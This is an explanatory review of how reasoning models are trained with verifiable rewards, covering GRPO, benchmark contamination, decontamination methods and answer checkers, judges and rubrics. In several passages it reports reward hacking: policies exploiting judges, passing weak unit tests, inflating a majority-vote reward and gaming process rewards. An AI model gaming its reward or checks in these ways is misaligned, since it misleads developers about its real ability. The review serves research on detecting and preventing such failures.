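# Rewards, metrics and test contamination in the training of reasoning models

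## How a reasoning model is trained and scored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long reasoning before giving its final answer. Developers train it first to predict text, then to imitate worked solutions, and finally to earn a reward that a program gives for correct answers. They then measure how often the model is right on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The reward and the benchmark score are both proxies for the ability to solve problems the model has not met before, which is harder to observe. Either number can rise while that ability stays the same, because the program may accept wrong answers or the benchmark's questions may already be in the training data.

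### The stages and their data

Most developers publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage in the development of one family of models, and the institute released the data with the paper.

A model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Olmo 3 was pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including crawled web text and academic PDFs. A much shorter mid-training stage followed, using 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The team deliberately included worked reasoning in this data. Further training on long documents then produced the base model. Mid-training alone raised the smaller Olmo 3 model's combined mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8, so a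 base model may owe much of its mathematical skill to data used well before any reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the base model to imitate worked answers. Olmo 3's SFT set has about 2.3 million examples, with questions from public collections and reasoning written by other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The SFT objective usually differs slightly from the pre-training objective. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which repeats the later training stages of the older OLMo 2, computes the SFT loss only on the assistant's tokens, so the model practises producing the solution and not the question. After SFT, Olmo 3 went through direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 200,000 pairs of responses, each with one response from a strong model and one from a weak model. DPO trains the model to make the strong model's response more likely relative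 to the weak model's.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs questions and a way to check the responses, but no worked solutions. Olmo 3 used 104,869 prompts: about 30,000 each in mathematics and precise instruction following, 23,000 in programming and 21,000 in general chat. Another language model grades the chat responses because no simple program can. On AIME 2025, thirty problems from an American school competition, the larger Olmo 3 model scored 66.2% after SFT, 70.7% after DPO and 72.5% after RLVR. Extending the RLVR run from 750 steps to 2,300 raised the score to 78.1%.

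Other developers order the stages differently. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, the company began with SFT on a few thousand examples, ran reinforcement learning, and then fine-tuned again. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), this second SFT set had about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others. The reasoning samples came from the model that had just finished reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, so any mistake in judging correctness could pass into the SFT data as well. The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning.

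### One step of RLVR

The model under training is the policy, and each complete response that it generates to a training problem is a rollout. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of the field, describe the basic step. The policy generates a group of G rollouts for one problem. A verifier, the program or model that decides whether a response earns the reward, compares each final answer with a reference answer, or runs each piece of code against tests, and returns a reward r_i of 1 or 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, then converts the rewards into advantages:

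A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the G rewards in the group. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two rollouts out of eight are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. Two rewards lie 0.75 above the mean and six lie 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. This follows the definition in Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), *Exploration vs Exploitation*, which divides by G, the number of rollouts, when computing the variance; dividing by G − 1 would give +1.62 and −0.54. If only one of the eight rollouts were correct, it would get +2.65; if seven were correct,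 each would get +0.38. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages. For example, the OLMo 2 rerun multiplies the verifier's score by ten, which makes both the numerator and the standard deviation ten times larger.

If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every r_i equals the mean and every numerator is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that problem, whether it solved it every time or never. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups and draw more prompts until the batch is full. They also don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so inflates the advantages on problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves. Without that division, the advantages in the worked example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

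Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a solution reaches the right number despite a faulty line, that line gets the same +1.73 as the line that led to the answer. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts by mistake also gets +1.73.

A real training step covers many problems. DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and trained R1-Zero for 10,400 such steps. To save time, the company generated 8,192 rollouts at once and split them into 16 batches, with one update per batch, so by the last batch the policy had already changed fifteen times since it generated the rollouts. Ratio clipping limits the effect of this drift. For each token, the algorithm divides the probability under the current policy by the probability under the policy that generated the rollouts. Once this ratio leaves a set band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing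 to the update. With a band of 20% either way, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability rises from 0.50 to above 0.60, or from 0.01 to above 0.012. Likely tokens therefore have more room to grow in absolute terms, which matters in the dispute over why some models improve on random rewards. DeepSeek found that a narrow band cuts off the learning signal for many tokens, while a wide one can make training unstable.

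### The standard benchmarks and their users

Five benchmarks come up again and again in this work.

- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems from a larger collection called MATH, with topics from pre-algebra to precalculus.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, supplies 30 harder problems a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
- GSM8K consists of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set.
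- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer by web search.
- SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects; the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

The sets are small. One more correct answer on a year's AIME moves the score by 3.3 points.

Developers rely on scores like these long before they publish any. Ettinger and colleagues used their evaluation suite to choose learning rates, data mixtures and saved versions of the model, and they estimated that evaluation took 10 to 20% of their computing budget while they developed the smaller model. Researchers also use scores to decide which training methods work, and customers use them to choose between products. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and similar policies at other companies, developers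 test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or computer intrusion, to help choose safeguards before a release. Most of these tests are not among the five above, but leaked questions and faulty grading can distort their results in the same way.

### Why the reward and the scores come apart

The training reward is the average score the verifier gives the policy's rollouts on the training problems. The validation score comes from problems that developers keep out of training and use to track the model's progress. The benchmark score comes from a test that ideally did not influence any earlier decision.

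Repeated training on the same problems is enough to make the training reward rise without a matching rise in the validation score. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training problems. The success rate on those problems and accuracy on MATH-500 both improved for the first five passes. After that, the success rate rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at around 72%. The validation score can also fall. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), where the task was to write programs with machine-checkable proofs, the validation reward peaked at 0.581 and fell to 0.539 by the end of the run, when the training reward was 0.752.

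In both of those runs the reward came from a real check. The gap has a different cause when the reward itself is an unreliable measure of correctness. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) covers training without reference answers, in which a rollout is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of the policy's own answers. Early on, this worked about as well as training on true answers. With more training, the majority-vote reward kept rising, but its agreement with the true answers and the validation score both fell. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

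A lower training reward does not necessarily mean lower benchmark scores. When Ettinger and colleagues trained on a mixture of domains, the reward in each domain was lower than in a run on that domain alone, yet the benchmark scores were as good or better. They suspect that the mixture prevents some reward hacking. They also found that training only on precise instructions raised the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows such instructions, but lowered the score on AlpacaEval, which rates general chat.

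In practice, the same dataset is often used for both validation and benchmarking. The 20-pass experiment used MATH-500 as its validation set, and many other papers report it as a final result. A developer who saves a dozen versions of a model, picks the one that scores highest on MATH-500, and publishes that score has selected partly for luck.

### Forms of contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines it more broadly, as any leak of information that gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test question.

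The simplest form of test contamination is a verbatim copy of a test problem in the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words of a MATH-500 problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question word for word, "2^24 a perfect nth power?", and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a comparable model from Meta, completed it as a different question.

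Paraphrases are harder to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training example a semantic duplicate if it shares the logical core of a test question, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. In one of their examples, the test question is about flattening a nested list in Python, and the training data contains a differently written function that does the same thing. Training on semantic duplicates is soft contamination. The definition is broad, and one could fairly object that flattening a list is a standard exercise that any programmer should have seen.

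It also matters whether the answers leaked along with the questions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) treats a test set as unsuitable for evaluation once both its questions and answers are in the training text. The harm is less obvious when only the questions leaked, but the scores can still mislead because the model has trained on the test's exact wording.

Leaks can enter at any stage. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, distinguish pre-training, fine-tuning and the period after deployment. In pre-training, leaks usually come from the web, where code repositories store benchmark problems next to their official solutions. In SFT, a leaked question typically arrives with a full worked answer for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning is a less familiar route. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5%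 of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning datasets. The Olmo team had filtered its data for overlap with its tests, and has since fixed the error. Under RLVR, only the verifier uses the reference answer; the policy gets a reward and never trains on the answer as text. That may partly explain why, according to *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), earlier detection methods do little better than guessing on leaks from this stage.

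Finally, contamination can occur during the test itself, when a model with web access looks up the question. Cleaning the training data doesn't prevent this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied the problem on medical benchmarks and distinguished pages that give only the question or its source from pages that also give the answer. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, a medical-exam benchmark. The researchers estimated that search-time contamination inflated scores by up to 4% across the benchmarks.

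## Selecting training problems and removing test questions

Most problems for RLVR come from sources with published answers, such as mathematics competitions, textbooks, online forums, and programming contests that supply their own tests. Benchmark questions come from the same sources, so a developer who gathers training problems is likely to collect test questions too.

### Problems with checkable answers

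Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) built *Big-Math* by selecting more than 250,000 problems from openly available collections. They kept open-ended problems with a single closed-form answer and left out multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess. Under GRPO, if the policy picks at random among four options, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts is right is 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%. The update then makes the reasoning that preceded the lucky guess more likely. The team also rewrote 47,000 of the excluded multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones.

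*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a much smaller set of about 17,000 competition problems, all with whole-number answers. Where the original answer was an expression such as (a + √b)/c, a language model changed the question to ask for a + b + c. Whole numbers are easy to compare, but different expressions can produce the same sum. If the true answer is (3 + √5)/2, the reference becomes 10, and a policy that arrives at (2 + √6)/2 also reports 10 and earns the reward.

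Realistic software tasks seldom come with a ready-made answer, so developers have to build a way to check solutions along with each problem. Cursor, which makes a programming tool with a built-in AI agent, outlines its method in *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the announcement of a model it trained jointly with Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Engineers specify a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of AI agents then build, test and refine the environment in which the policy will work. Cursor has not released these environments or said how many there are.

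Problem collections overlap because their compilers copied from the same competitions and from one another. A problem that appears five times gets five times the weight in training. Duplicates do more harm when one copy is in the training set and another is in the validation set, since the validation score then partly measures memorization. Developers remove duplicates with the same matching methods they use to find test questions.

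### Filtering by pass rate

Because a group with identical rewards teaches the policy nothing, developers select problems by pass rate, the share of attempts that the policy gets right. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that all G rollouts earn the same reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts, the probability that all are correct or all are wrong is 0.8% for a problem that the policy solves half the time, 43% for one it solves 90% of the time, and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Doubling the group to 16 rollouts lowers the last figure to 44% but requires generating twice as much text.

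Some developers filter prompts before training. The Olmo 3 team generated eight rollouts for each prompt and dropped prompts with a pass rate above 62.5%, meaning six or more successes. Yu and colleagues filter during training, replacing every group whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. The Olmo 3 team also does this.

Filtering problems before training saves computing time later, but it relies on few attempts per problem. If the policy solves a problem one time in ten, it will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, so dropping every problem with no successes would remove many that the policy could have learned from. Pass rates also go out of date. A problem that the policy solved 30% of the time at the start may be routine after a thousand steps, so it makes sense to filter again during the run. A pass rate of zero can mean either that the problem is hard or that its answer key is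 wrong.

As models get stronger, fewer existing problems are suitable for training them. Cursor reports that it had to design many of its problems so that even frontier models fail at them, because a model stops learning from tasks once it solves them routinely. The model being trained must still solve the new problems occasionally.

### Matching text

Decontamination is the removal of test questions from training data. The developer first decides which tests to check the data against and which part of each test to compare. Hugging Face's *smollm3 evaluation datasets* is a working list of these choices for the post-training data of a small open model. It gives the column to compare for each benchmark, such as the "Question" column of GPQA Diamond. The training data is not checked against benchmarks missing from the list.

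The next step, normalisation, removes differences that don't matter. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols, keeping only letters and digits. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) normalises more lightly. It standardises Unicode characters, strips punctuation and splits the text at spaces, but keeps capital letters, so "Find" and "find" remain different words.

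The program then looks for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that occur in both the test question and the training data. A common choice is n = 13, which OpenAI used for GPT-3 and *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* still uses. For GPT-4, OpenAI instead searched for three random 50-character stretches from each test question.

Searching for shorter runs of matching words finds more copied questions, but it also flags more text that matches by coincidence, such as the eight-word phrase "Which of the following statements is true about". Meta used 8-grams in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For some benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, so many questions matched that the company could not usefully estimate how much contamination had raised the score. On the MATH benchmark, a low threshold flagged many questions, but the flagged material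 did not improve performance.

When a test question matches a training document, the developer can delete the document or, if training has finished, drop the question and recompute the score. OpenAI dropped the matching questions for GPT-4 and found very little effect on most results. It acknowledged that its search could miss a copy with slightly different wording. It also checked only the pre-training data, because it considered the later training set far too small to be likely to contain any particular question. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, which contains ZebraLogic puzzles, is a counterexample.

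### A reworded question

Consider this test question, invented for the purpose:

"A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell that day?"

The question has 23 words and therefore eleven 13-grams. Suppose the training data contains the same question with "double the number" in place of "twice as many". Nine words match before the change and eleven after it. Neither run reaches 13 words, so a 13-gram filter finds nothing. An 8-gram filter finds six matches and flags the question.

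Now suppose that the training data has this version:

"In the morning a baker sells 12 loaves, and in the afternoon she sells double that number. What is her total for the day?"

The answer is still 36, and the solution takes the same two steps. But the longest run of words the two versions share is "a baker sells 12 loaves", which is five words, or 19 characters without the spaces. The 13-gram filter, the 8-gram filter and the search for 50-character stretches all miss the match. A German translation would share almost nothing with the original except the number 12.

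Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed how much this weakness can matter in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). They reworded or translated the test questions of MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on the altered questions. The model scored on a par with GPT-4, then the strongest model available, although n-gram filters did not flag its training data. Because the contamination was deliberate, the result is an upper limit on the damage and is little guide to the typical case. Yang and colleagues also looked for accidental leaks, and found that 8 to 18% of HumanEval overlapped with widely used pre-training collections such as RedPajama and StarCoder-Data.

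### Matching meaning

Yang and colleagues proposed a two-stage filter, and later work has kept its basic design. First, an embedding model turns every test question and training document into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program then finds the training documents closest to each test question, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. In the second stage, a language model checks whether each pair are versions of the same problem. He, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied both stages to *DeepMath-103K*, an open RLVR set of about 103,000 mostly difficult problems, to remove paraphrases of questions in a range of benchmarks.

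The second stage is necessary because similarity alone doesn't establish that a training problem duplicates a test question. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data for neighbours of the ZebraLogic puzzles, they found that, apart from exact copies, most of the close matches were easier puzzles of the same type. For two programming benchmarks, they therefore took candidates from the most similar 0.1% of the data and asked a Gemini model to label each pair of training and test problems as exact, equivalent, subset, superset or unrelated. They checked 190 labels by hand and had a stronger model review the positive ones. The labels were mostly correct, but the Gemini model sometimes mislabelled training problems that contained the test problem as one part.

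The number of candidates sent to the judge also matters. Checking only the closest match for each problem from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, turned up a semantic duplicate for 28.4% of the problems, while checking the closest hundred turned up one for 75.9%. A developer who sends only a few candidates to save money may wrongly conclude that the data is clean.

The computation needed for embedding is the other limit. Embedding about 260 gigabytes of text took eight H100 processors roughly two days and covered all of Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data but only 1% of the data for its base model. An RLVR set of 100,000 problems is small enough for a developer to check in full. For trillions of tokens of pre-training text, word matching is still the practical method, even though it can miss paraphrases.

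Even a perfect judge would need a rule for borderline cases. If the baker sells 15 loaves in the morning instead of 12, the answer changes to 45 but the method stays the same. A strict filter would remove that question, and applying the same standard everywhere would remove a large part of the elementary arithmetic problems.

### GPQA in the training data of Soofi S

Two cases from July 2026 show how test material can enter training data despite developers' efforts to exclude it. The first is Soofi S, an open German and English model from a publicly funded consortium of German research institutes and companies. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a small dataset called QA-base that the team added to the last part of pre-training. It was supposed to contain paraphrases of the training questions from 25 standard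 benchmarks, so that the model would learn the usual formats. Shortly after the release, outsiders found that the published data also contained paraphrases of GPQA's test questions, including GPQA Diamond, in English and machine-translated German.

The consortium's program selected GPQA's test questions because it looked for data named "train". GPQA has no training questions, but the whole test is published on Hugging Face as a single file set, which has that name by default. When the team checked the rest of QA-base, it found the same mistake with three more benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, none of which it had used to evaluate the model.

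QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for this stage, but the model went through it ten times. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 over the same period, a gain equivalent to about 22 of the 198 questions. The team followed the scores during training but noticed nothing odd, because the rise was gradual and other scores rose too, with HumanEval up 18.3 points and the science and mathematics part of MMLU up 9.0. Droste and colleagues conclude that slow inflation looks the same as real improvement on a training curve. The curve therefore can't be used to work out how many of the 11.1 points came from the leak.

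The consortium withdrew its GPQA results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison. It also withdrew a group of supposedly held-out tests because GPQA was one of them. The team said the rankings did not change. In an update to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), project participants such as Nicolas Flores-Herr of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS argued that the incident showed the value of openness, since outsiders could find the fault only because the data was public. They also pointed to the company Ellamind's evaluation on unpublished questions, which confirmed the model's results. Ellamind belongs to the consortium, and several of its staff worked on the model, so its evaluation was not independent.

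For future models, the team keeps a list of approved files for each benchmark, based on the benchmark's original publication, and screens the final training mixture for n-gram overlap with the tests. The list addresses the cause of the leak, but the n-gram screen would probably have missed many of the leaked questions because they were paraphrases and half of the languages involved were not English.

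### Cursor's own code in the training data of Grok 4.5

The second case is CursorBench, Cursor's internal benchmark for programming agents. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that its tasks come from real sessions by the company's engineers. A tool matches accepted code with the request that produced it, which gives a reference solution and a question. Many of the tasks come from Cursor's private codebase, which Jain says makes models less likely to have seen them in training.

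That protection works against other companies, but Cursor then began to train large models itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, after SpaceXAI acquired Cursor. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor's users and, by accident, an earlier snapshot of Cursor's own codebase. Cursor disclosed this in a footnote to its announcement, where it acknowledged that Grok 4.5 has an advantage on CursorBench, called the exact impact "unclear", and gave this as the reason for leaving the score out.

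How much the snapshot helped depends on its date, which Cursor did not give. If it was older than a given task, it would have helped only by making the model familiar with the surrounding code. If it was newer, the model may have trained on the accepted solution, which would amount to a leaked answer.

Cursor removed the snapshot from the data for future models and promised a larger update to the benchmark. The caption on its product page, *Grok 4.5*, still listed CursorBench among the results shown, without the disclosure. Version 4.0 of the benchmark later added new, longer problems. Cursor's results table for version 4.1 includes Grok 4.6 and 4.7 but not Grok 4.5.

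### Canary strings and undisclosed data

Benchmark authors can help keep test questions out of training data by putting a canary string, a long random identifier, in the benchmark's files, usually with a request not to train on any document that contains it. Because the string occurs nowhere else, a developer can find those documents with a simple search and drop them. The string also provides a test after training, since a model that can complete it from its first few characters has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it.

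The method depends on the string staying with the questions and on developers looking for it. GPQA's files have a canary in a separate column next to each question. A program that reads only the question and answer columns leaves out the canary, and so does anyone who posts a question on a forum, translates it or rewords it. A model's failure to complete the string is therefore weak evidence that its training data was clean.

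All these filters work only on data that the developer holds. Many research groups run RLVR on a base model from another company, and cleaning their own problem set does not change what the base model has already learned. For example, removing MATH-500 questions from the reinforcement-learning data would not remove them from Qwen2.5.

Outsiders can sometimes get a rough idea of contamination by searching public training collections. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* found matches for 13.2% of MMLU's questions in the Pile, an open pre-training collection from 2020, and for 28.4% in the newer DCLM-baseline. For GPQA, the figure is 0.0% in both. The search matches text, so it misses paraphrases, and a company's private training data may differ a great deal from either collection.

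*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models and found that developers had provided adequate information about the overlap between training and test data for only nine. For most of the others, outsiders could not measure the overlap because they had no access to the training data.

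## Building the reward: answer checkers, unit tests, judges and rubrics

After choosing the problems, the developer needs an automatic way to score the rollouts. Training R1-Zero required more than five million scores, far too many for human graders. If a problem has a short final answer, a simple program can compare the model's answer with a reference. Other tasks require running code, checking a proof or scoring with a second model, and some methods use no answer key.

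### Answer checkers

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, normalises it, and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. For example, if the reference is 1/2 and a response ends with "so the probability is 0.5", the checker should extract 0.5 and accept it as equivalent to 1/2.

The prompt usually tells the policy to put its final answer in a LaTeX box so that the checker can find it. If there is no box, a strict checker gives no reward, while a lenient one searches the rest of the text, for example for the last number. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends the strict kind. In one of Verma's evaluations on GSM8K, the model used up its 512 tokens before it reached the box, and a lenient checker took a number from the middle of the working, which made the model look broken. Verma then turned off the long reasoning,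 raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and accepted only boxed answers. The model scored 90.5%, about the same as the base model's 89.5%.

Normalisation removes differences in notation. *Math-Verify*, a widely used checker from Hugging Face, reduces "10 cm" to 10 and "x = 1" to 1, and repairs common LaTeX mistakes. It then converts the answer into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

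To test equivalence, Math-Verify first compares the two strings, which don't match for "1/2" and "0.5". It then checks whether the two numbers agree to a set precision and whether their difference simplifies to zero. Both checks succeed here, so the response gets its reward. PyTorch's reward code for the MATH dataset uses Math-Verify if the package is installed and otherwise compares the strings after trimming spaces, so the same response can get a reward of 1 on one machine and 0 on another.

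Numeric comparison needs some tolerance, or 0.33333 would not match 1/3. But a tolerance that suits fractions can be too loose for large whole numbers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. If the reference is 10,000, it accepts 10,001, so whole-number answers need an exact comparison.

For some problems, a program can check an answer without a reference answer. In the puzzle Countdown, the policy combines given numbers to reach a target, and the program evaluates the resulting expression. A program can also check counterexamples. To refute the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, the policy can offer n = 40, and a program can confirm that the result, 1,681, is 41 × 41. Writing a separate checking program for every theorem takes a lot of work, so *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic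 Verifiers* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write them for theorems in group theory, ring theory and number theory. One author then judged 177 of the policy's answers by hand, 101 of which the programs had accepted, and traced no error to a faulty program. This is encouraging, but 177 answers are too few to rule out rare faults, which the policy can learn to exploit during reinforcement learning.

### Unit tests and proof checkers

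For programming problems, the verifier runs the policy's code on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The reward is usually 1 only if every test passes. The developer needs the tests, a time limit, and a sandbox (an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage).

Passing the tests shows only that the code works on the tested inputs. Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, and the tests use the pairs (2, 5) and (1, 3). A function that always returns the second number passes both. Adding (5, 2) would catch it. More tests help, but they have to be correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites. Most of those tests rejected the correct solution. The policy must also be unable to edit the tests or the program that runs them.

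A proof checker gives a stronger guarantee. The policy writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Checking a proof usually takes seconds, although finding one can take years. The surrounding software also has to reject proofs that add new axioms or use Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

A proof checker's kernel verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. In Lean, division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 equals 0. If the person or model translating a problem declares its quantities as natural numbers when they should be fractions, the policy can earn the reward for proving something that is false in the original problem. Contradictory assumptions are worse, since anything can be proved from them. Proof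 checkers therefore suit problems that experts have already formalised with care, and are riskier when a model does the translation.

### Judges that see the reference answer

Fixed rules can't anticipate every correct way of writing an answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π written as 90° and "3 hours" written as "180 minutes". A language model can recognise such pairs as equivalent. It receives the reference answer and the policy's answer, often with the question, and outputs whether they match. Some judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, while others give only the verdict.

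Running a judge model on every rollout is slow, and small judges sometimes reason their way to the wrong verdict on easy cases. Huang and colleagues therefore used a hybrid, in which the judge checks only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rule-based checker Math-Verify alone, and with Math-Verify plus a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0 with the rules and 57.3 with the hybrid, which took 25.7% more training time. Both figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so luck may account for part of the 2.3-point difference. On a set of general science questions, where answers vary more in form, the gap was 3.6 points.

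The judge in a hybrid can overturn a rejection by the rules but not an acceptance. The hybrid therefore accepts every wrong answer that the rules accept, plus any that the judge lets through. This makes it a worse choice than the rules alone if the policy learns to exploit the judge, as happened during training with some of the judges in these experiments.

The benefit of using a judge depends on the kind of answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with both kinds of verifier. The choice made little difference on DeepScaleR, a problem set with mostly numeric answers, but a large difference on problems whose answers are more complex mathematical objects. For a set like DAPO's, where every answer is a whole number, a judge would add computation and risk for little gain.

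### Rubrics and process rewards

Medical advice, essays and other open-ended responses have no single correct answer to check them against. A rubric breaks the assessment into criteria that a judge can mark one at a time. For a question about chest pain, it might give five points for telling the user to seek emergency care, three for not suggesting a dose of any drug, and two for asking how long the pain has lasted. A response that meets only the first two criteria scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8.

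The judge can mark a criterion wrongly, and the rubric can leave out something important. A better judge helps only with marking errors. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which policies trained on rubrics with a strong judge met more of the criteria, but judges comparing the responses without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts. How the rubric is written also matters. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, policies scored 35.9 when trained with rubrics based on reference answers and 32.0 when a model wrote the rubrics without reference answers.

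All these rewards score a response as a whole, whereas a process reward scores each step. Developers collect solutions with a label for every step, train a model to predict the labels, and use its scores during reinforcement learning. The labels are expensive, and according to Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of those in PRM800K, a large public collection, are wrong. The trained model can also give high scores to steps that only look like good reasoning. When researchers rephrased the responses of a policy trained on such a reward, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

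One cautious design uses the process reward only when every rollout in a group fails, and otherwise relies on the answer checker. This avoided the reward hacking that appeared when the process reward was the only reward.

### Majority vote

Reference answers take a lot of work to produce for hard problems and don't exist for unsolved ones. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with a vote. For each problem, the policy generates 64 responses, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Responses that match the label get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. To save computing time, the team trained on only 32 of the 64 responses.

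Test-time reinforcement learning is so named because the models were trained on the benchmark questions themselves, without their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell slightly on GPQA Diamond, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on the others.

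Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the mid-level ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, using an average of 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones is likely reaching the token limit or garbling its final answers, and a reward for agreement discourages both.

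#### Why wrong labels can give correct rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the correct answer is 7 and eight rollouts answer 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12, 20 and 31. The majority label is 3, so the two rollouts that answered 3 are wrongly rewarded and the one that answered 7 is wrongly denied a reward. The other five answers are wrong and get 0, as they should, so five of the eight rewards are correct despite the wrong label.

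The model's answers to the AIME problems were even more scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses on average. When a problem's label is correct, all the rewards for that problem are correct too. Since 37% of the labels were correct, the problems with wrong labels must have given correct rewards about 87% of the time for 92% of all rewards to be right (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.87 = 0.92).

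The 92% should be compared with a baseline of about 87%. The model initially solved 12.9% of the problems, so giving every response a reward of 0 would have been right that often, while teaching the policy nothing. The errors also affect learning. In the example with eight rollouts, GRPO gives each wrong answer of 3 an advantage of +1.73 and the correct answer of 7 an advantage of −0.58.

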